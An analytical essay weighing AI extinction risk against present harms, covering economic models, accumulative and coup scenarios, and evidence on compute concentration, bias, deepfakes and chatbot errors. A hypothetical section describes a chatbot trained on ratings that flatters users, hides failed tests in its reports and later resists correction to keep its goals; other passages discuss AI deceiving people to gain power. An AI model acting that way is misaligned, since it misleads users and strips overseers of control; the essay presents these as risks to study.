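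Few people would accept a 97 per cent chance of death for a 3 per cent chance of living to 1,400. The calculation that favours this gamble treats every extra year as equally valuable, however many years someone already has. In slides from November, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) showed how much such assumptions matter. He asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10 per cent a year. The answer was 33 per cent for people with a fairly high tolerance for risk, and 2 per cent or less for more cautious people, who gain little from consuming more. But if AI also halved the death rate by curing diseases such as cancer, even cautious people would accept about 25 per cent. So a person can worry about extinction without being a longtermist, but may find it harder to justify delaying AI for very long.

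### Why not wait for better evidence?

Societies usually learn to control a technology by watching it go wrong. People who want action now say this would not work for a loss of control over AI, because nobody would be able to apply the lesson afterwards. Swoboda and colleagues write that if superintelligence is dangerous, humanity "likely gets only one chance to get the response right".

Sceptics have answered that people would have plenty of chances to prevent or stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and others have argued that an AI would depend on humans for electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy, which is a long way off. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, once said that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers, although he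 has since become more worried.

Swoboda and his co-authors divide these opportunities into those that come before a superintelligence exists and those that come after. They have little faith in the later ones, because a system that plans and persuades better than any human could raise money, deceive people and find other sources of power. This reply follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that such a system is coming. But it makes Pinker's solution the important one, because if the only reliable time to stop a superintelligence is before somebody builds it, governments need the power to do so by then.

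That power takes time to create. Price observes that NASA at least had procedures for hearing its engineers, though those procedures failed, while AI has no comparable institution. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that Congress was unlikely to consider new AI safety laws before January 2027, because the House of Representatives had gone home to campaign. Jacob Coxon thought the danger could rise sharply as early as 2027 or 2028. If he is right, there is hardly any time to spare. But the recess also delays protection against present harms, and slow lawmaking does not by itself show which bill Congress should consider first.

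At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", and called this "a total dereliction of duty", according to NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher*. The three previous summits in the series had produced only voluntary agreements. Russell wants governments to act because he believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to slow down but expect their investors to fire them if they do so alone.

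Yoshua Bengio emphasizes more how little anyone knows. Asked by an interviewer whether AI's benefits outweighed its dangers, he replied, "You have to weigh in the uncertainty," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Pioneer Admits* (2026). He also worries that evidence is arriving faster than remedies. At the launch of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

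Neither Russell nor Bengio denies that AI is already doing harm. In the same interview, Russell warned that AI could replace workers in India's back offices, and that handing every decision to a machine turns people into something "less than a human being". In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio described bias, fake content and privacy violations as "already well-established". In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) lists the concentration of power as one of three catastrophic risks, alongside loss of control and destruction by small groups. In 2023, Gebru and her colleagues had named the concentration of power among the harms already under way. But mentioning a harm in a speech is easy, and the groups that protested before the Bletchley summit were complaining about where governments put their effort.

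### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a fortune. You don't believe him, so he keeps raising the sum until even a one in a billion chance of getting it seems worth more than the wallet. This raises an obvious objection to Price. If even a tiny chance of a large enough catastrophe is reason to act, anyone can block any technology by inventing a terrible story about it.

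Price accepts the point in principle but replies that people should consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, which rules out most invented stories. Price adds that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". In one large survey of AI researchers, the median was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. These numbers are judgements, but Price notes that nobody had run large statistical trials on the shuttle's seals either. People have to use the estimates they have when doing nothing is itself a choice.

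The second reply is only as good as the estimates. A mugger can claim to be 10 per cent likely to pay, but the claim gives you no reason to hand over the wallet. People who count only the living have a further defence. Their stakes are enormous but limited to about eight billion lives, so at some point a probability becomes too small to justify action. The longtermist argument is much more exposed to the mugger because the number of possible future people can always be larger, so in practice it never reaches that point.

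### How much is enough?

Governments that take extreme AI risk seriously must still decide how much to spend on reducing it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tries to work out that amount while giving no weight to future generations. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than annual national income per person. The right amount to spend then depends on how far spending can reduce the risk.

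Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years. He also assumes that half of this risk is removable in principle, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety, and the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of national income every year. If the risk is only 0.1 per cent, the first dollar buys about 30 cents' worth, and the best level is zero. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of them, because the risk was too low or the money did too little good.

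Price's standard is much stricter than Jones's. A one in a thousand chance of extinction is ten thousand times worse than the aviation record that Price suggests as a limit, yet under Jones's model it would not justify spending any money to reduce it. Both standards can be reasonable. Investigating a danger or asking companies what they know costs little, and that may be all a small risk deserves until someone finds a remedy that works.

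The larger estimates depend heavily on such a remedy. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that society should give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption each year even if the risk is as low as the sceptical AI scientist Yann LeCun believes. But their comparison assumes that the money buys complete safety, which nobody can currently provide. Jones does not assume a perfect remedy, but his figure for what the money can achieve is a guess. He also weighs safety against private consumption, so his results give no reason to take the money from people who work on present harms.

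## The view that the two concerns are complementary

In Jones's model, money spent on extreme risk serves no other purpose. People who hold the complementary view doubt that work on extreme risk can be separated so neatly from work on present harms. They argue that present harms and extreme risks share several causes, so removing one of those causes reduces both.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) make a grander claim in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They describe AI safety as a search for control and AI ethics as a search for justice, and conclude that a truly safe system must also be just. That doesn't follow, because a government could use a reliable, obedient and perfectly controllable surveillance system against its critics. The claim about causes is more modest and easier to check.

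### Causes in common

Engineers can't tell from a large language model's billions of parameters why it gave a particular answer. If a bank relies on such a system to refuse a loan, the applicant may never learn what counted against her. Engineers face the same difficulty when they need to know whether the system would behave differently when nobody is watching. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers study this problem under the name of transparency, and safety researchers under the name of interpretability. They also pair accountability with "scalable oversight", the supervision of systems that do more work, or harder work, than people can check.

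The two concerns may still need separate solutions even if they share a problem. The applicant wants a reason she can understand and somebody she can appeal to, and a complete map of the network would give her neither.

Makers also have to give a system a target they can measure, which is seldom exactly what they want. Swoboda and colleagues recall King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that he couldn't eat. Competition makes such mistakes harder to correct, because a company that stops to fix them may lose customers to one that doesn't. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind firms that hand more authority to AI systems.

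The companies also answer to few outsiders. Employers owe human workers a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but Kulveit and colleagues find few comparable duties when AI does the same work. Gebru and her colleagues complained that firms keep their training data secret, and a firm that can do that may also be able to withhold a worrying test result.

### One chatbot, from flattery to loss of control

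Suppose a company wants its chatbot to be helpful. It can't measure helpfulness directly, so it asks users to rate the answers and trains the model to earn high ratings. Because people often like being agreed with, the model learns to praise hopeless business plans, and later it congratulates a man on his decision to stop taking his medicine.

All the causes above contribute to this case. Ratings were a poor measure of whether the chatbot helped. Engineers trying to remove the flattery cannot look up which of the model's parameters produce it. The company might lose customers to a competitor if it made the model blunter. If no law requires the company to report how often its chatbot endorses something dangerous, outsiders may learn about it only from the man's family.

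Next, the company uses the same kind of training on a system that writes software on its own for a week. Its supervisor has time to read the final report but not the code. The system may get a better rating for hiding a failed test than for reporting it, so training can teach it to mislead people wherever that is easier than doing the work. If the software runs a power station, the people in charge will believe they have control when they don't.

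Safety researchers fear a further stage, in which the system resists correction. Swoboda and colleagues list staying switched on, gaining resources and protecting one's current goals among the aims that would help with almost any other. A system that had come to pursue high ratings for their own sake, and could plan well enough, would have a reason to stop anyone from changing how people rate it. This requires much more than earlier stages such as flattery, which needs only training that rewards it. The system must keep pursuing a goal from training once it is in use, and plan around anyone who gets in its way. A critic can therefore accept the earlier stages, up to and including the false report, without accepting this one.

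The chatbot could also do great damage without resisting anyone. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI can offer limitless patience and affection, which few people get from their friends, and that a growing number of users already call chatbots close friends. They imagine AI companions becoming people's advisers, therapists, romantic partners and source of news. Social media companies have already made their feeds more addictive by testing variations on users, and better systems could find people's weaknesses faster. People who got their opinions from products designed to please them might struggle to notice what was going wrong, let alone agree on what to do.

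### How harms could add up to a catastrophe

A stronger version of the complementary view holds that present harms can themselves grow into an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes this "accumulative" catastrophe from the "decisive" kind usually discussed, which is a sudden, large event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions interact and weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

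Her scenario, set in 2040, starts from problems that critics of AI companies already complain about. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Surveillance leads people to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. Governments busy with crises at home can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

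Kasirzadeh anticipates the reply that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She answers that today's world is far more tightly connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon spread worldwide. But the speed at which Covid-19 spread is poor evidence that the damage from such a crisis would be permanent.

The scenario also includes large harms. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and an attack blacks out three continents, which would be a disaster for even the best-run society. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is, but she sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than a sudden takeover, and she asks for computer simulations to test it. She also accepts that some social harms have no existential implications. Her argument therefore gives people who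 fear extinction a reason to care about disinformation and surveillance, but not about every injustice on DAIR's list.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss that could happen without any collapse. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these institutions cannot run without people. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to workers, who spend much of it on what they want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given even autocrats a reason to educate people and keep some popular support. If AI does the work and taxes on its profits fund the state, the state depends less on its citizens and that reason weakens. Companies that gain from replacing people can also use their wealth to shape laws and opinion in favour of replacing more.

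People could grow richer during this process and still lose their say in what the economy produces. In the worse version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues believe that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps their scenario step by step and concludes that much of the work would lie in managing how AI enters society and making sure that people can still afford to live, which are familiar concerns to trade unionists.

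Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts leave out people who fight back. He argues that in them each problem makes the next one worse, and alarm or anger never slows anything down. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people still have to decide to walk through. The objection is a little unfair, because Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, though governments respond with more of it, and Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. But resistance tends to fail in both accounts, and neither shows that it would fail everywhere.

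If Jedlička is right, campaigns against data centres and facial recognition oppose present harm and could also help prevent a slow catastrophe. He also warns that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before any such AI exists, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

### Seizing power with AI

The two lists of dangers overlap most on the concentration of power, which Gebru and her colleagues count as a present harm. Davidson and colleagues (2025) treat it as an extreme risk in *AI-enabled coups*, arguing that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that established democracies are also at risk.

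*AI-enabled coups* makes an argument similar to that of Kulveit and colleagues, but over a much shorter period. Even a dictator now needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. Machines that did their jobs would remove that protection. A reader commenting on the forum LessWrong added that a coup by humans could also make it easier for AI systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters would have to entrust a great deal to their systems and could hardly recruit many people to monitor them.

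A reader who cares only about present harm might accept all this and still object that Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and cyberattacks, while firms can gain too much power over workers or newspapers with far less capable systems. Even so, anyone who wants to limit the power of AI companies can use this argument to persuade people who have not been moved by the plight of data workers.

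### Attempts to make peace

Proposals for reconciling the two communities predate the pause letter. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) observed that both had the same problem with the rest of the field, where most researchers were trying to make AI more capable. As long as those researchers built AI for its own sake, people worried about its short-term or long-term consequences would struggle.

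*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) proposes that people concerned with the distant future should pay attention to today's policies, research and collaborations, because these could strongly affect what happens later. People concerned with privacy or bias could use the first group's forecasting and contingency planning. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also remark that technology can show "strong path dependence" (quoted in Price), meaning that decisions made now may narrow later choices. For example, a government that has never inspected hiring software will have no experienced inspectors when it wants to examine something more dangerous.

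In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) proposed that researchers separate how advanced an AI system is from how soon its effects arrive, and treat both as matters of degree. This draws attention to systems well beyond today's but far short of superintelligence, which a choice between present harms and extinction leaves out.

In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested a truce to pursue a few measures that both sides might want, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Sætra and Danaher say such a truce may be unlikely where critics distrust their opponents' motives. They recommend the methods that companies use to manage risk, with everyone placing each danger on a chart by its likelihood and impact. In their own tentative chart, bias is extremely likely but less severe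 than extinction, while runaway AI is unlikely but has the worst possible impact.

On this view, responses would have to be proportionate to each risk and consistent with one another. A company can tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Likewise, a person can admit that extinction is possible without agreeing to do anything about it yet. Sætra and Danaher compare the quarrel to a meeting at a chemical firm, where one executive worries about spills and another about whether such a carbon-intensive business has a future. Competent managers would plan for both. But the executives work for the same firm and presumably trust each other's motives, whereas Bender and Gebru do not trust the motives of the people they would have to plan with.

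### What the peacemakers leave unsettled

Shared causes don't settle how to divide effort between present harms and extinction risk. Bad wiring causes both electric shocks and fires, and a landlord who replaces it reduces both, but he still has to decide how much to spend on fire escapes. Even Kasirzadeh, who connects the two concerns, proposes two sets of institutions, both of which would need staff and money. She wants central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, to guard against a decisive catastrophe. She also wants a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, to guard against an accumulative one.

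Price argues that scarce resources are a reason for a joined-up approach, which lowers the risk of inefficient specialisation. This is good advice for choosing what to do first, because work that serves both purposes achieves more with the same resources. Eventually that work will run out, and someone will have to choose between the two concerns.

Another worry is political. People may say "both matter" when they intend to carry on as before. The Bletchley declaration named both kinds of danger, but its joint work covered only the most capable models. If research on extreme risk already has more money, a statement that both matter will preserve the difference unless budgets change. The best reply is to agree on something that outsiders can check. Stix and Maas named specific measures, such as audits, and anyone can see whether the audits take place. Kasirzadeh asks safety researchers to give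 equal attention to how social harms compound, which would change the work some of them do.

Bender disagrees more fundamentally. She has said that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Sætra and Danaher report that she also called them powerful "johnny-come-latelys" who overlook the critics' long-standing work. Someone who thinks language models only string words together has little reason to join a programme for supervising superhuman ones. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) are less dismissive. Their position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, takes the long-term risks of very powerful AI seriously, but argues that extreme positions about superintelligence undermine efforts to govern AI.

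Defenders of the complementary view can answer that a slow catastrophe doesn't require a superintelligence. But it still requires more capable AI than Bender would grant. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, AI systems handle their own maintenance and even creative development, and Kulveit and colleagues assume machines that could replace people in nearly all mental work.

One part of their account would hold even if AI turned out to work less well than promised. They expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace. If a firm trains no apprentices because it believed exaggerated claims about AI, the skills disappear whether or not the AI works, so the exaggeration that Bender attacks would be enough to cause the damage. The damage would probably not be permanent, though, because a firm whose AI failed would have to start hiring and training people again.

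### Would curbing ordinary recklessness be enough?

If present harms and extinction risk have the same causes, studying extinction may seem unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues call this line of thought the argument from human frailty. On this view, AI becomes dangerous only through familiar human failings, such as designers who don't think ahead, users who trust a product too much and regulators who serve their own interests. The roboticist Noel Sharkey blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". People already have good reasons to fight these failings, whatever they think about extinction. In this argument, fighting them would also reduce the risk of extinction, so there would be little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

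Swoboda and colleagues doubt that human failings lie behind every such danger. Researchers in different countries might each publish harmless work that becomes dangerous when combined, though none of them was reckless. A defender could call their lack of coordination a failing too, but if every bad outcome counts as a human failing, then "prevent human failings" just means "prevent bad outcomes". To give useful advice, the defender would have to say which failings matter most, and finding that out may require studying the scenarios they wanted to ignore.

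They add that people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. That is a fair reason for humility, but it applies equally to researchers who study takeover scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues still concede that many serious risks from AI would shrink if people dealt with ordinary human limitations. A careful company would have doctors check the flattering chatbot's medical answers before release, which might well save the man who stopped taking his medicine. But the same company would still not know how to rate a week of AI work that none of its employees could follow.

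## How large the present harms are

How much effort people should put into curbing ordinary recklessness depends partly on how much damage it does. Researchers have measured parts of all three harms on Gebru and her colleagues' list: concentration of power, oppression and damage to the information ecosystem. They have counted chips, court decisions and footnotes fairly well, because these leave public records, but they know much less about how many people AI has hurt.

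### Concentration of power

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. To compare the different specialised chips that run advanced AI, Epoch converts them into equivalents of the H100, a common Nvidia chip, based on their top speed. The conversion is rough, because a chip with a high top speed may suit some jobs badly. The data also leave out some owners.

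OpenAI and Anthropic rent, rather than own, nearly all the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of chip use in December 2025 of about 1.7 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its customers. The leading laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI capacity, though Epoch AI expects that their share may become much larger within a few years.

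The laboratories rent from cloud companies, and there are few of those too. Synergy Research Group's estimates for the third quarter of 2026, published in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3*, give Amazon 26 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent. Their combined 61 per cent is slightly less than the 63 per cent in Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) a year earlier. Some of the difference went to newer companies, including Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business, which entered the top ten with 2 and 3 per cent, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*. But the market grew so fast that the big three's smaller share was worth about $102 billion, up from about $67 billion the year before.

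Cloud market shares also depend on what the analyst counts. Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* reports that early in 2026 the same three companies had 63 per cent of all cloud infrastructure but 67 per cent of the public cloud, which excludes services hosted for a single customer.

Investment is the most striking measure of the companies' power, but also the least informative. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the companies' own plans and finds that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to make $720 billion to $740 billion of capital investments in 2026. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Few rivals could match that, but the spending may not pay off, and investors have begun to doubt that it will. After the companies published their quarterly results, their combined market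 value fell by almost $900 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Google, Meta and Amazon together had a negative free cash flow of $45.2 billion, meaning their investments used more cash than their businesses brought in.

Businesses also buy most of their access to language models from a few developers. Menlo Ventures estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88 per cent of this market. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which it ranked first. It also estimated that OpenAI's share had fallen from 50 per cent to 27 per cent in two years, so customers can evidently leave a market leader when another company offers something better.

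All these numbers measure size, whereas power is the ability to make people accept terms they would refuse if they had an alternative. Evidence of power has to come from what happens when people try to leave. In its 2025 decision on cloud services, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed supplier in a year. Some customers may have stayed because they were satisfied, but the regulator also found that technical obstacles and fees for moving data made switching hard.

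Governments buy AI services from private companies. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian and its partners reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Many people who worry about the power of technology companies welcomed the decision, but it showed that a private supplier could withdraw services that part of a state's military relied on. It is hard to find out how much governments depend on each supplier of language models, because no public register lists the contracts in a comparable form.

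| Measure | Figure | Size or power? |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies' share of AI chips | 71% | Size, with some power over laboratories that rent |
| Three companies' share of cloud infrastructure | 61% | Size |
| Four companies' planned investment in 2026 | $720–740 billion | Size |
| Three developers' share of the business market for models | 88% | Size; the leader changed within two years |
| British cloud customers who switch supplier in a year | Under 1% | Power, so far as obstacles keep them from leaving |
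| Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit | One case | Power |

### Prejudice, sexual abuse and exploited work

Most evidence that language models discriminate comes from experiments that change one detail about a person and keep the rest the same. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues changed the dialect. They paired tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English and asked GPT-4 and several older models to judge the writers. In imaginary criminal trials where the only evidence was a piece of the defendant's writing, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of the African American English speakers and 62.1 per cent of the others. In murder cases where the choice was between life in prison and execution, they chose execution for 27.7 per cent of the African American English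 speakers and 22.8 per cent of the others.

Hofmann and his colleagues also asked the models directly about Black people, and the newer ones gave mostly favourable answers. Training had reduced openly racist statements but had not removed the prejudice about dialect. No court decides cases this way, so the percentages are weak evidence of what happens to real defendants. The models also date from 2019 to 2023.

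Tests of hiring are closer to how companies use AI, and they have found bias in opposite directions. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models by having them rank the same CVs under different names by how well they matched a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of tests, and women's names in only 11 per cent. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested newer chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the employer and an instruction to be selective, the models preferred Black candidates to white ones and women to men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 per cent.

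These two studies used different kinds of model and different tasks, so they can't show that an old prejudice has reversed. Although neither followed real applicants, they do show that a name can still affect who gets an interview, and that nobody can predict the direction of the effect without testing the particular system.

Having a person make the final decision may do little to correct an AI system's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI system. When the advice was severely biased, participants followed it up to 90 per cent of the time.

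Such systems assess a very large number of people. In a lawsuit alleging age discrimination, the software company Workday told a court in California that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its tools in the period at issue. Workday denies that its software discriminates. The figure covers ordinary screening software as well as newer AI, and it doesn't measure how many rejections were unfair.

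The best-documented harm from automated welfare decisions came from the Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme, which used no language model. Between 2015 and 2019, the scheme estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and demanded repayment of benefits on that basis. The federal judge who approved a settlement found that it had asserted at least A$1.76 billion of invalid debts against about 433,000 people. Critics of AI can fairly cite Robodebt as a warning about careless automation, but not as a measure of the harm generative AI does.

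Sexual images are a clearer case, because generative AI makes them far easier to produce. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made over 11 days. In *Grok Floods X with Sexualized Images* (2026), it estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in that time, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not look at users' requests, so it could not distinguish altered photographs of real people from images of invented people.

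Surveys can be used to count victims instead of images. In *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse*, UNICEF (2026) estimated from research in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The estimate depends on what children were willing to tell an interviewer, and some victims never learn that such pictures exist. Still, it is among the few estimates of how many people any AI harm has affected across several countries.

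The evidence about data workers consists mostly of journalism and small surveys. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that a contractor paid workers in Nairobi between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax to label descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture, so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, 2025) reported a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, whose median pay was $15 an hour and a quarter of whom relied on public assistance. The union found these workers partly through its own contacts, so they may not be typical. The worst cases justify better rules on pay and counselling even if they are unusual.

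Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction also point to war. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* relays a 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Citing unnamed intelligence officers, Abraham reported that Israel's army used a system called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and another called "Where's Daddy?" to track them to their family homes, where the army bombed them. The army told the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, and that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence from different sources.

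Abraham described Lavender as a program that scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 according to how closely they resembled known militants. That description doesn't require a language model, so the case is evidence about automated targeting in general. The Nation adds that the United States and Iran have both reportedly used Anthropic's models in their war. Those are language models, but the article doesn't explain what either country used them for, so we can't tell what part they played in any death.

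### Errors in news, courts and research

When people ask a chatbot about the news, it often gets something wrong. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW, the journalists asked questions such as whether Trump could run for a third term and graded about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The EBU and BBC report at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common problem was bad sourcing, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster, affecting 31 per cent of answers. According to the EBU (2025), 20 per cent had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

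Gemini accounts for much of the total. Significant problems appeared in 76 per cent of its answers, so if each assistant gave the same number of answers, the average for the other three was about 35 per cent. The assistants were also improving. On questions from the BBC, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in a study published in February 2025 to 37 per cent in the later study, according to ASIS International. A Polish version of the study found similar results to the international one (Markowska, 2026, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*).

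The journalists who graded the answers work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience. They couldn't favour one assistant over another, because the names were hidden, but they knew that a machine had written every answer. They also didn't test what readers believed after reading the answers. Relatively few online news readers got news from AI assistants in 2025 (7 per cent, or 15 per cent of those under 25).

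Later tests gave conflicting results on how bad the assistants are. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions in a study published in May 2026. Nearly 36 per cent of their answers about elections contained a factual error, and Grok's rate was close to 52 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Some of these errors may be the grader's, because Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, though experts had helped to build it. In August Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, even after its staff had published corrections.

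None of these tests measured how people would have fared without a chatbot, but *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) compares chatbots with search engines. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, turned false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia into questions and put them to both. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that now appear above search results did worse. So switching from a search engine to a chatbot may protect people better against foreign propaganda, but reading only the AI summaries may leave them worse off. The test covered only this kind of falsehood, and a chatbot that recognises foreign propaganda can still get other facts wrong, such as the date of a local election.

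A separate worry is how much of the web AI now writes. Graphite, a marketing company, ran an AI detector over 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and 2025. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), it estimated that the AI-generated share of new articles reached about half in late 2024 and then stopped rising. This estimate is uncertain because detectors make mistakes and many writers now mix their own sentences with a model's. Graphite also found that the articles people reach through Google were still mostly written by humans.

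Legal citations that AI makes up can be checked against court records. In 2023 a judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings, which contained 2,334 decisions by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Some of them turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer, so the mistakes fall heavily on people already at a disadvantage.

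Charlotin doesn't think the problem is a major one. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he credits most of the decline to better AI. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* uses his data to argue that the problem is accelerating, because the first half of 2026 brought 574 American cases, more than the 526 in all of 2025. Both comparisons are accurate, but the more recent quarters support Charlotin's view.

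A fall in recorded cases may still overstate the improvement. Legal Reader cites an analysis by LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, of 3,609 errors in filings. Of these, 53 per cent were citations of cases that didn't exist, 26 per cent were misdescriptions of real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations. A clerk can discover an invented case in a minute, but has to read a real judgment to find out that it doesn't support the argument. If better models replace the first kind of mistake with the second, judges will notice fewer of them.

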